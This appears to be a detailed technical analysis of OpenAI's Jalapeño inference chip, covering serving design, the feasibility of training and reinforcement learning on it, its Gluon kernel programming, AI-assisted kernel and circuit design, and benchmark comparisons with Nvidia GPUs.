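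Forys and colleagues also found that separation helps only when prefill makes up a large share of the work. Their results are good evidence about GPUs but weak evidence about Jalapeño. Their simulator leaves out queues and program launch times, the kinds of delay OpenAI designed Jalapeño to reduce, so it can't show the benefit of that design. The most capable memory they considered also had a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, about half of Jalapeño's.

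Actual traffic may favour separating prefill from decode more than OpenAI's benchmark does. According to *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, recommends separate pools when the network is fast and requests have more than eight prompt tokens for every answer token. OpenAI's test requests, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, are exactly at that threshold. In the commercial service that the study examined, the median was about 70 prompt tokens per answer token. These ratios can overstate the prefill work, though, because a cached prompt token needs almost no prefill.

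Nvidia goes beyond two pools by splitting decode itself between Rubin GPUs and Groq 3 LPUs. It says the pair delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 system for a model with 2 trillion weights and a 400,000-token prompt, at 400 tokens per second per user. That gain comes from both the newer GPU and the split. Nvidia also estimates up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt for Rubin alone and up to ten times for the pair, which suggests that adding the LPUs roughly doubles revenue per megawatt.

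In the first outside benchmark of the Groq rack, reported by Tom's Hardware, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, about four times as fast as the next public service. But the rack was serving one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services were shared. The model also has only 31 billion weights and fits in a single LPU rack, so the result is little evidence about pairing LPUs with GPUs for a model with trillions of weights.

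Nvidia and OpenAI also disagree about speculative decoding. Nvidia suggests running the draft model on LPUs and the large model on GPUs, while OpenAI keeps both on the same chips. Separating the models requires only two short messages per round of guesses, one in each direction. If each took 5 microseconds, they would add 10 microseconds to a pass that takes Jalapeño about 1.4 milliseconds on DeepSeek R1. Separation is therefore reasonable on a fast network, and Shan and colleagues' warning about lost time applies mainly to slow networks.

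Nvidia's change of plans is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's caution. Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip specialised for prefill, but dropped it from its roadmap after the Groq deal in December 2025. Within a few months, it had changed its mind about which phase needed a specialised chip. A data-centre operator that had bought thousands of prefill chips couldn't have changed course as easily.

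Shan and colleagues accept that separation can still be the better choice where demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large, and its total is probably steadier than a small company's. Ho told Axios that Nvidia and AMD chips will remain in OpenAI's fleet alongside Jalapeño, so OpenAI could send different kinds of work to different chips while keeping each request on one kind. OpenAI has not published a test of Jalapeño with separate pools, which would be the most direct way to compare the two approaches.

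### What training would need

OpenAI's argument for a shared pool also counts against leaving out training. When fewer people use a model at night, an operator can train on idle GPUs, but idle Jalapeños can run only other inference work, such as overnight batch jobs.

Training starts with the same calculation as prefill. The model processes a long text and predicts each next token, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for each weight, which indicates how changing the weight would change the error. Finally, an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from AMD, describes three matrix multiplications per layer, with one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as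 much arithmetic as prefill on the same text.

It also takes much more memory. The widely used optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per weight:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise "master" copy, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
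| Average gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

For inference, the same model needs only 0.5 terabytes with 4-bit weights. But memory capacity does not stop Jalapeño from training. The 2,048-chip system has 475 terabytes (432 TiB) of memory, so the 16 terabytes needed for training would fill about 3 per cent of it. A single rack, with 29.7 terabytes, could also hold them.

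The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass. If the software keeps only the vector that enters each layer and recalculates the rest, a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions needs about 0.9 megabytes per token. A batch of a million tokens per rack would take up another 0.9 terabytes.

The network would probably be fast enough for training too. If each of the sixteen racks trained its own copy of the model on different text, the racks would have to add up their gradients after every step. Each chip would send about 29 gigabytes, which would take 0.15 seconds over the global links, while a step on a batch of 16 million tokens would take several seconds.

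The main unknown is how well the chip handles higher-precision arithmetic. The known matrix rates are 13.4 PFLOP/s for MXFP4 and 3.4 PFLOP/s for MXFP8. OpenAI has published no matrix rate for BF16, the 16-bit format that most training uses, or for 32-bit numbers. It has also published no rate for the vector engine, which would probably run the optimiser. The chip seems to have some BF16 hardware, because one of OpenAI's slides mentions improvements to a BF16 multiplier.

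Halving the precision of the multipliers from 8 to 4 bits quadruples their speed. If the same is true from 16 to 8 bits, the BF16 rate would be about 0.84 PFLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, reaches about 1 PFLOP/s with the same 700-watt rating. Running at 40 per cent of the estimated rate, 2,048 Jalapeños would take about seven weeks to train a trillion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, if each token used 32 billion of the weights.

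TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* therefore probably goes too far in reporting that the chip "cannot train models at all". Axios more cautiously wrote that OpenAI did not design it for training. Training would still be a poor use of Jalapeño because, like prefill, it is limited mainly by arithmetic and would waste most of the memory bandwidth that sets this chip apart. OpenAI would also have to write and test training software for a chip with no advantage over the GPUs it already has.

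### Is four-bit arithmetic enough?

Tom's Hardware remarked that MXFP4 "may not be enough for training". If it were enough, Jalapeño could train at its highest arithmetic rate.

In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD GPUs that support MXFP4 directly. They switched the three matrix multiplications from 8 bits to MXFP4 one after another and measured how much more text the model needed to reach the same quality.

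| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Extra training text |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 8–9% |
| Forward pass and input gradients | 10–11% |
| All three, including weight gradients | 26–27% |
| All three, with a fixed Hadamard rotation | 8–9% |

Rounding degraded the weight gradients most. A Hadamard rotation mixes the numbers in a block, which spreads one large value over all of them so that it no longer forces a coarse scale on the rest. The rotation cancels out in the multiplication, so without rounding the result would be unchanged. With the rotation, each step ran 20 per cent faster than with 8-bit numbers. After allowing for the extra text, training was 9 to 10 per cent faster overall.

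Wang and colleagues addressed a different problem when training GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model. The optimiser adjusts a precise master copy of each weight, but the multiplications use a rounded copy. With a block scale of 1/8, two neighbouring values in MXFP4 are 0.5 and 0.75. If a master weight moves from 0.624 to 0.626, the rounded weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.75, and it may jump back at the next step. Their software detects weights that keep jumping and moves their master copies to the nearest 4-bit value. Training in MXFP4 had taken 20 per cent more steps than in BF16, and this method reduced the difference to 5 per cent. The GPUs only simulated MXFP4, so the study did not measure any gain in speed.

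The two studies disagree about whether to use randomness. Wang and colleagues use random rotations and round some numbers up or down at random, while Cim and colleagues found that either technique made training fail once the weight gradients were in MXFP4. The studies used different models and settings, and Cim and colleagues caution that a recipe may not carry over to another model, which is a serious drawback for a company about to spend months on a single training run.

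*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods for training in Nvidia's 4-bit format, using models with 8 and 30 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens. It concludes that some layers must stay in higher precision. Wang and colleagues also kept the router, the final output layer, the master weights and Adam's averages above 4 bits in their MXFP4 runs.

So Tom's Hardware was right that MXFP4 is not enough by itself, although it can handle most of the multiplications in models of this size. If 10 per cent of the arithmetic stayed in BF16 at the estimated 0.84 PFLOP/s, it would take up 64 per cent of the calculation time and reduce the overall rate from 13.4 to about 5.4 PFLOP/s. The undisclosed BF16 rate therefore matters even for training that runs mostly in 4 bits.

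### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The model first generates many answers, called samples or rollouts, to a set of problems. A program or another model scores them, and the optimiser changes the weights to make the good answers more likely. Only the last step needs a backward pass. Generating the samples is ordinary inference and often the slowest part, so *QaRL* (2026) proposes generating them with low-precision weights.

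OpenAI could therefore generate samples on Jalapeños and update the weights on GPUs, though it has not said whether it plans to. This split would fit current practice. *FP8-RL* (2026) notes that most systems already use different software for the two jobs, and *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that GPUs are fully used only when the two jobs run separately, without waiting for each other.

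After each update, the GPUs would have to send new weights to the Jalapeños. A trillion 4-bit weights could reach a rack in about 0.6 seconds through the sixteen host connections, if the sender and the network could keep up. Generating thousands of long answers would take much longer.

Numerical differences are a harder problem. The usual update rule assumes that the model being trained also produced the samples. If the trainer and the sampler round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. If the trainer gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 0.1 per cent lower than the sampler does, it gives the whole answer only 37 per cent of the sampler's probability, because the token probabilities multiply.

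*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing two training runs of the same mixture-of-experts model, one with an ordinary sampler and one with a sampler that matched the trainer exactly. The training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the ordinary sampler, but kept rising to 0.753 with the matched one.

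A Jalapeño and an Nvidia GPU are unlikely to produce exactly the same results, because their matrix units add numbers in different orders and round at different points. The *Score Centering* study lists different precisions and separately written software among the worst cases of mismatch, and this pairing could involve both.

Developers can limit the damage in several ways. The trainer can weight each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, capping extreme values. For mixture-of-experts models, the sampler can record which experts it used so that the trainer uses the same ones. *QaRL* makes the trainer imitate the sampler's rounding while it keeps a precise master copy of the model's weights.

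These methods work less well in 4-bit formats, which are Jalapeño's fastest. According to *QUADS* (2026), reweighting the samples is not enough at that precision, because the available values are 32 times as far apart as in a common 8-bit format. Sampling in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, would be safer, and *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) shows that Nvidia's GPUs can train in the same format. Jalapeño's 8-bit arithmetic is only a quarter as fast as its 4-bit arithmetic, but memory bandwidth limits most of the sampling, and reading 8-bit weights takes only twice as much bandwidth as reading 4-bit weights.

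The alternative is to use the same system for sampling and training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used a single engine and a single set of weights for both, so it needed no weight transfers or low-precision copy for sampling. Small numerical differences remained because sampling and training still used different kernels. OpenAI can use one system for both on its GPUs, but on Jalapeño it would first have to write software for the backward pass and the optimiser.

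## How the chip is programmed, and what AI contributed to it

On Jalapeño, software makes many decisions that a GPU makes in hardware, such as where data goes and which core does which work. Most of these decisions are written into the kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations. One kernel might multiply a vector by a weight matrix, and another might run attention for one layer. A kernel specifies which tile of the matrix to fetch, which engine to use and where to put the result.

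Many different kernels can give the same correct answer at very different speeds. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI starts with kernels that work correctly, then uses an internal AI system to make them fast.

### From Triton to Gluon

OpenAI's older kernel language, Triton, hides much of a GPU's detail from the programmer, who writes one program that produces one tile of the output. The GPU runs many copies of this program, and each copy uses its own ID number to determine its tile. A 1,024-by-1,024 output divided into 128-by-128 tiles takes 64 copies. The Triton compiler decides which thread holds which values and when to copy data into fast memory.

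In Gluon, the language OpenAI uses for Jalapeño, programmers still write one program that runs as many copies, but they make those decisions themselves. Shan and colleagues explain that on Nvidia's GPUs, Gluon has commands that correspond directly to instructions for the matrix unit, the copy engine and the barriers. Because Gluon also runs on Nvidia's hardware, OpenAI seems to have extended an existing language for Jalapeño, although TechInsights describes Gluon as custom-made.

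A GPU's hardware scheduler gives each copy of a program to whichever core is free. On Jalapeño, each copy stays on one physical core as a persistent thread and works through the tiles that the programmer assigned to it. The design depends on this fixed assignment because each slice of memory holds particular weights.

OpenAI has not published a Gluon program for Jalapeño, but the disclosed features suggest how one would multiply a vector by a matrix whose columns are spread over the 64 slices. Each core would go through these steps:

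1. The core uses its own number to calculate which columns it is responsible for.
2. It prefetches the first tile of those columns from its slice's memory.
3. It prefetches the next tile, then waits on the semaphore that signals the arrival of the current one.
4. It multiplies the current tile by the matching input numbers and adds the result to its partial sums.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used all its tiles.
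6. It passes its partial sums to the collective network and receives its share of the finished outputs.

OpenAI describes this style as "local tensors, explicit communication, and predictable synchronization". A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a vector or a matrix. In the steps above, data crosses the chip only in step 6, and a programmer can see this in the code. On a GPU, a programmer cannot tell from the code how far the data for an ordinary read has to travel.

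### Linear Layouts

Gluon's most unusual feature is the layout, a rule that assigns each element of a tensor to a piece of hardware. On a GPU, for example, a layout might assign the element at row 6, column 7 to the fifth register of warp 9. For Jalapeño, an OpenAI abstraction called TensorInfo records the layout explicitly. Shan and colleagues think it uses Linear Layouts, a mathematical system that OpenAI invented for layouts.

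Linear Layouts treats every position as a string of binary digits. Suppose that four cores share a four-by-four matrix, with four numbers in each core. Two digits give an element's row, $r_1 r_0$, and two give its column, $c_1 c_0$. On the hardware side, two digits give the core, $k_1 k_0$, and two give the slot in that core's memory, $s_1 s_0$. If each core holds one quarter of the matrix, a two-by-two block, the layout is

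$$\begin{pmatrix}k_1\\ k_0\\ s_1\\ s_0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r_1\\ r_0\\ c_1\\ c_0\end{pmatrix}$$

The element in row 2, column 3 (counting from zero) has the digits 1, 0, 1, 1. The matrix turns them into 1, 1, 0, 1, which means core 3, slot 1.

Suppose the previous step left one whole row in each core, so that the core's digits were $r_1 r_0$, and the chip now has to change to the block layout. The core's first digit is $r_1$ in both layouts, so no numbers move between the pair of cores 0 and 1 and the pair 2 and 3. The second digit changes from $r_0$ to $c_1$. These two digits are equal for half the elements, which stay where they are. The other half swap places with elements in the other core of their pair. A compiler can derive all this from the two matrices. Without such a system, programmers have to write a separate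 conversion for each pair of layouts and can easily make mistakes.

The same algebra can prevent a common traffic jam. Fast memory usually consists of several banks, each of which can deliver one number at a time. If column 0 of the example matrix is in bank 0, column 1 in bank 1 and so on, a core can read a whole row at once. But a column takes four turns because all its numbers are in the same bank. The remedy, called swizzling, is to add the row's digits to the column's digits, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0:

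| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | bank 0 | bank 1 | bank 2 | bank 3 |
| Row 1 | bank 1 | bank 0 | bank 3 | bank 2 |
| Row 2 | bank 2 | bank 3 | bank 0 | bank 1 |
| Row 3 | bank 3 | bank 2 | bank 1 | bank 0 |

Every row and every column now uses all four banks, so the core can read either in one turn.

Layouts described with binary digits work best when sizes are powers of two, but the sizes in real models aren't always powers of two. The vectors in GPT-OSS 120B have 2,880 numbers, or 90 strips of 32. If the software divides these strips among 64 slices, 26 slices get two strips and 38 get one, so the step takes as long as it would with 128 strips. Cutting a 2,880-by-2,880 matrix in both directions gives 8,100 tiles, which the software can share out almost evenly, but the slices then have more partial results to combine. Linear Layouts can describe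 both arrangements and convert between them, but it doesn't determine which is faster.

### A kernel that loops on the chip

If each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers needed ten kernel launches and each launch took 2 microseconds, the launches alone would add 1.2 milliseconds per token. Jalapeño's fastest time between tokens on that model is 1.43 milliseconds.

OpenAI therefore puts the whole model into one megakernel, much as TileRT does on Nvidia's GPUs. OpenAI's version, nicknamed the "gigakernel", also loops on the chip, returning from the last layer to the first for the next token without waiting for the host processor.

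Most of the saving comes from merging the layers. With one launch per token and an assumed 5-microsecond round trip to the host, the loop would save only another 0.3 per cent on DeepSeek R1. The loop should matter more in speculative decoding. If a small draft model ran seven passes in a row at 50 microseconds each, a round trip to the host would lengthen each pass by a tenth.

The loop also makes the software more complicated. Answers end at different times and new requests keep arriving, so the host has to add and remove users while the kernel is running. OpenAI has not described how its serving engine, Teacup, does this.

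### A simulator called chilisim

OpenAI can test a kernel in its simulator, chilisim, without running it on a chip. Shan and colleagues report that chilisim's results are within 5 per cent of hardware measurements. They do not say whether this figure is an average or a worst case, or which kernels OpenAI used for the comparison.

Even if every prediction is within 5 per cent of the true time, the simulator can't reliably rank kernels of similar speed. If it predicts 100 microseconds for one kernel and 108 for another, the true times could be 105 and 103. The predictions have to differ by about 10 per cent before the order is certain, unless both errors are in the same direction. The simulator can still rule out much slower kernels without running them on a chip, leaving only those of similar speed to be compared on real hardware.

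To find out why a kernel is slow, engineers use a trace, a record of what each part of the chip was doing at each moment. It might show that the matrix engine keeps stopping because one tile arrives late. Tracing was limited on A0, the first version of the silicon, and is much better on B0. OpenAI therefore got its published results with poorer diagnostic tools than it will have for the production chip.

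### What the AI has to search

ServeTheHome's account of the slides lists mapping, placement, scheduling and pipelining as jobs for AI that would be laborious for a person. In a matrix multiplication, these jobs include deciding which core computes what, where the weights go, in what order a core uses the tiles and how far ahead it prefetches them.

There are seven ways to divide a matrix over 64 slices by powers of two, from 1 by 64 to 64 by 1. With five tile sizes, eight prefetch distances and four orders, one matrix has 1,120 possible kernels. At one test per second, a computer could try them all in 19 minutes. But the output layout of each matrix has to work as the input layout for the next, so the best kernel for one may be bad for the next. Four matrices together have about 1.6 trillion combinations, which would take 50,000 years to test at the same rate.

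Autotuners, which automatically try many settings, are much older than language models, and Triton includes one. A language model can do more because it can use a trace to identify the likely cause of a delay, then rewrite the kernel instead of only changing its settings. OpenAI has not compared Codex with an ordinary autotuner on Jalapeño, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a language model.

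Whether Codex tunes the prefetching is also less certain than some reports suggest. TechInsights describes this as OpenAI's solution, but Shan and colleagues, who had visited the lab, say only that they think OpenAI did this. OpenAI's own post says more generally that AI optimises how work is "mapped, placed, scheduled, and coordinated". Prefetching is part of scheduling, so the guess is a good one.

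### AI-written kernels

OpenAI's most direct evidence of AI's contribution is a comparison on GPT-OSS, in which AI-generated versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI validated the AI-generated versions end to end on the chip.

OpenAI itself cautions that the figures apply to the selected blocks and not to the full model. The effect on the full model depends on how much of the running time these blocks take up. If they account for a share $f$ of the time and become $s$ times as fast, the whole model becomes

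$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast.

| Share of time in the selected blocks | Whole model, blocks 1.5× as fast | Whole model, blocks 1.8× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.11× | 1.15× |
| 60% | 1.25× | 1.36× |
| 90% | 1.43× | 1.67× |

Attention and experts account for most of the computation in GPT-OSS, so the "selected" blocks could cover a large share of it, but "selected" could also mean a few blocks at a few batch sizes. If OpenAI picked the blocks that improved most, the typical block improved less.

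OpenAI also has not said how long its experts spent on their kernels, so the strength of the human baseline is unclear. The experts had limited tracing on a chip that had only just come back from the factory, and a few more weeks might have closed much of the gap. That may not matter to a company in a hurry, since the AI's kernels were faster when OpenAI needed them.

The speed with which OpenAI adapted new models to the chip is better evidence. Using Codex with GPT-Astra, it brought three open-weight models that were not in its production plan to what it calls high performance within two months. These are presumably the three models in its benchmark (GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5), none of which it had designed Jalapeño around. Kimi K2.5 largely follows DeepSeek's architecture, including its compressed form of attention, so much of the work on one must have carried over to the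 other.

This result involves complete models, unlike the block comparison. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that all three models scored as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they do on Nvidia's chips. That rules out serious mistakes in the kernels, though small numerical errors might not show up in such an easy test.

Performance was still rising quickly in August, when throughput at some speeds per user more than doubled in less than two weeks. Part of the gain came from better kernels, and part came from splitting a model over 32 chips instead of eight, a change the team made in eight days.

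### Who wrote the kernels

The SemiAnalysis article seems to contradict itself about the role of people in writing kernels. It describes hand-tuned kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, written almost like assembly language, in which a programmer spells out individual machine instructions. But it also says that early kernel work had a "human in the loop", that this changed with a more powerful internal version of Codex, and that Codex wrote the kernels for DeepSeek's attention without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

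These statements are consistent if they describe different times. OpenAI's experts must have written some GPT-OSS kernels themselves, because the AI versions were compared with theirs. People and Codex then worked together for a while. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's type of attention until it ran the benchmark, and by then Codex could write them alone. "Hand-tuned" probably refers to how detailed the code is, regardless of who wrote it.

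The DeepSeek case is the most impressive of these, but Codex was adapting a known method to Jalapeño, since DeepSeek has published GPU kernels for its attention. People had also built the tools that let Codex work alone, including the language, the correctness tests and a custom sanitizer, which catches programming errors such as reads from the wrong part of memory. The claim that no kernel engineer intervened must come from OpenAI, since visitors to a lab can't check weeks of earlier work.

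Codex can also write programs for Jalapeño that are unrelated to language models. OpenAI showed the analysts a fluid simulation and the 1993 video game Doom, which Codex had ported from prompts alone. Doom ran at 36 frames per second, about the speed of the original game. The demonstrations show that the chip is flexible, but not that Codex can make any program run fast on it.

### AI and the chip's circuits

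OpenAI also used AI to improve the arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI described these circuits in XLS, an open-source set of hardware design tools that began at Google. In XLS, the designer describes the calculation much as in ordinary software and the tools divide it into clock cycles, whereas a conventional hardware language requires the designer to specify what the circuit does in each cycle. An AI model can rewrite the XLS description, test it quickly as software, and then use the tools to estimate the size of the resulting circuit.

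zartbot considers this the key condition for the whole approach, and puts it as changing the language first and bringing in the AI afterwards. OpenAI's later work suggests that the condition mattered more for older models. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, the company described the Jalapeño improvements in more detail, along with similar work on AMD's chips. On AMD's designs, the models rewrote code in SystemVerilog, a conventional hardware language.

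*AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarized that report. OpenAI started using GPT-4o to help design Jalapeño in early 2025. In the vector unit, the model changed the adders, the multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and the division of work into clock cycles. In the matrix unit, it redesigned the floating-point circuits and the low-precision multiply-and-add circuits.

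One new multiplier was about 15 per cent smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. These improvements are probably related, because a two-cycle multiplier has to store its intermediate result between cycles and a one-cycle multiplier doesn't. The one-cycle version does, however, have to finish within 0.59 nanoseconds, the length of a cycle at 1.70 gigahertz. A new adder was also about 15 per cent smaller but still took two cycles.

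It is unclear how these figures relate to the 56 per cent improvement in a BF16 multiplier reported at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome lists it among gains in "PPA" (power, performance and area) without saying which of the three improved. A 56 per cent reduction in area would be hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent figure if both describe the same multiplier. OpenAI may have multiplied area by delay, a common way to score a circuit. Halving the delay and cutting the area by 12 per cent would reduce that product by exactly 56 per cent, and with a 15 per cent cut in area the reduction would be 57.5 per cent. The match is suggestive, but no published account confirms this explanation, and the 56 per cent should not be read as a reduction in area.

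The figures for whole units are more useful:

| Unit | Reported in August | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Vector unit | 8% smaller | about 13% smaller |
| Matrix unit | 10% smaller | about 10% smaller |

The November figures count only standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that design software combines into larger ones. This may explain the difference for the vector unit. If standard cells take up about 60 per cent of the unit and memory the rest, shrinking the cells' total area by 13 per cent makes the whole unit about 8 per cent smaller. Shan and colleagues also heard that the new circuits were faster and used less power, but OpenAI did not specify the voltage and temperature used for the comparison.

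According to 凤凰网, tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work at the intended speed, but not how much area the changes saved, because nobody manufactured a version without AI's changes to compare against.

These gains are useful but modest. A matrix unit that is 10 per cent smaller leaves room for 11 per cent more arithmetic in the same space. If the matrix units take up 30 per cent of the die (an illustrative figure), the saving is about 28 square millimetres, or 3 per cent of the die. AI seems to have improved the kernels more than the circuits, and OpenAI can keep improving the kernels after the chip is made.

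AMD's experience is the best outside evidence that the method works. OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14 per cent, although AMD's engineers had already optimised those blocks heavily. AMD included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture. AMD supplies OpenAI, but a chip company is unlikely to put a worse circuit into its main product to please a customer.

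### What people still did

OpenAI's timeline slide dates Jalapeño's architecture concept to late 2024, before the company began using GPT-4o on the design. People therefore seem to have chosen the chip's unusual features, such as the memory slices and the separate collective network. Shan and colleagues say GPT-5.6 Sol helped design the chip, but that model came out after the November 2025 tape-out, so it could have contributed only to the software or the B0 revision.

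People also supplied the circuits that the AI improved. On OpenAI's podcast, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company took components that humans had already optimised and applied large amounts of computing power to them. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as doubting that any of the improvements were beyond human designers, who would have needed weeks to find them. On this account, AI mainly saved time. Brockman's phrase "massive area reductions" overstates reductions of 8 to 13 per cent.

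According to Lorica's summary, Richard Ho also explained how AI shortened parts of the development cycle and why better tools could make expert engineering teams far more productive. OpenAI's project needed many such experts, including Broadcom's.

AI also seems to have changed how the team worked. Chip designers usually fix the specification early, because every late change means more testing. OpenAI instead let the specification develop as the team measured, verified and revised the design, and it made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL code. Changing a design that late is only safe if verification is fast. OpenAI credits AI with shortening verification, but has published no figures for the time saved.

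### Hard to program by hand

Writing a correct kernel for Jalapeño requires only a clear understanding of where data is and when it moves. Making it fast takes hundreds of good choices about tiles, layouts and prefetching, which depend on one another and change with the shape of each matrix. OpenAI is betting that AI can make these choices in place of the hardware.

The bet suits OpenAI better than it would suit a company that sells chips. Nvidia has thousands of customers running different programs, and many want decent speed without any tuning. OpenAI needs Jalapeño to run a small number of models extremely well. In the planned 100-megawatt deployment of about 80,000 chips, kernels that made a model 10 per cent faster would add about as much capacity as 8,000 more chips, which justifies a very expensive search for faster kernels for each model.

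New models are the weak point, because each new family needs its own kernels and may run poorly until Codex finds a good layout for it. TechInsights considers the software's immaturity a weakness. The models running on the chip by August were not the newest, and Nvidia and AMD had already published results for larger ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

Errors are another risk. A kernel that omits one wait on a semaphore will give the right answer whenever the data arrives in time, which could be in nearly every test, and then fail under heavy load. Such bugs are hard to find in 3,000 lines of code written by a colleague, and harder to find if no engineer has read the code. The approach therefore depends as much on OpenAI's sanitizer and tests as on Codex's ability to make kernels fast. OpenAI has not reported how many faulty kernels the sanitizer and tests catch or miss.

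OpenAI gave Codex a language with explicit communication, a layout system that guarantees correct conversions, and a simulator to test its ideas. Good tools therefore seem to matter as much to an AI programmer as to a human one. This is evidence against Shan and colleagues' conclusion that if Jalapeño succeeds, AI will have made the industry's obsession with programming models and perfect compilers obsolete, though OpenAI could do without a compiler that finds the fastest kernel by itself.

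AI can also write better kernels for GPUs, which complicates the comparison with Nvidia. TileRT's speed on Nvidia's B200s suggests that existing GPUs could run much faster with better software. AI weakens Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, its long-established programming platform, because a newcomer no longer needs years to build a library of kernels. But if both companies use AI to tune their kernels, Jalapeño keeps only the part of its lead that comes from the hardware. OpenAI could measure that part by having Codex tune kernels for the same models on a GB300 for the same amount of time.

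## What the benchmark runs show about the design

The detailed performance figures for Jalapeño come from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, in which a test program sends requests to a serving system and records how quickly the tokens come back. Testers repeat this with different numbers of simultaneous users and different ways of dividing the model among chips, and each run gives one point on the curve of speed against throughput. Each of OpenAI's requests had about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens, with no earlier conversation to reuse.

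Shan and colleagues watched OpenAI's runs on A0 silicon, which is a weaker check than the usual InferenceX procedure. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every point on the public dashboard links to a recipe and a log, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's runs because it doesn't sell the chip.

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the best InferenceX results for other chips as of July 2026. The comparison chip is Nvidia's GB200 for GPT-OSS 120B and the newer GB300 for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. TechRadar noticed that OpenAI published no GB300 figure for GPT-OSS.

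### The results

OpenAI's "mixed" throughput counts both prompt and answer tokens, and about eight in nine of the tokens below are prompt tokens. OpenAI divides this throughput by each package's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's figure comes first in each cell.

| | GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 | DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | Kimi K2.5, against GB300 |
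|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, tokens per second per kW | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5×) |
| Shortest time for a whole request | 1.03 / 1.80 s (1.7×) | 1.65 / 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.56 / 5.31 s (3.4×) |
| Shortest time between tokens | 0.69 / 1.87 ms (2.7×) | 1.43 / 5.90 ms (4.1×) | 1.44 / 5.48 ms (3.8×) |
| Throughput per kW at the rival's fastest speed | 22,935 / 427 (54×) | 12,258 / 118 (104×) | 6,744 / 120 (56×) |

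OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage grew further on its own frontier models, and suggests that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads get larger. It gave no figures for those models, and the public results don't show the trend. Every ratio measuring Jalapeño's advantage is lower on Kimi K2.5 than on DeepSeek R1, although Kimi has about 50 per cent more weights. Kimi is not a clean test of size, though, because it uses slightly fewer weights per token. TNW and ServeTheHome both reported that the advantage was widest on Kimi, but OpenAI's numbers show that it was widest on DeepSeek for speed and on GPT-OSS for peak throughput.

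On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño's lead is much smaller for the whole request than for the time between tokens, probably because its first token is slow. The GB200's reported times are 1.87 milliseconds per token and 1.80 seconds for the whole request, so the average answer must have been a little shorter than 1,000 tokens. If it was 900 tokens, and both times came from the same runs, the first token took about 0.4 seconds on Jalapeño and 0.1 on the GB200. GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion weights per token, so one Jalapeño at its peak rate could do the arithmetic for the prompt in under 10 milliseconds. Most of the 0.4 seconds is probably overhead from immature software.

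### Against a GB300 with multi-token prediction

None of the systems in the table used speculative decoding. OpenAI labels all three comparisons as single-token, although ServeTheHome's live report says at one point that the Nvidia baselines used speculative decoding. The GB300's top speed on DeepSeek R1 supports OpenAI's label. It reaches 169 tokens per second per user in the table, whereas *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows a GB300 reaching 300 with multi-token prediction.

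Companies that serve models on GPUs commonly use multi-token prediction, so OpenAI also compared Jalapeño generating one token at a time with a GB300 that used multi-token prediction. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño still had about 1.5 times the GB300's peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower latency for the whole request.

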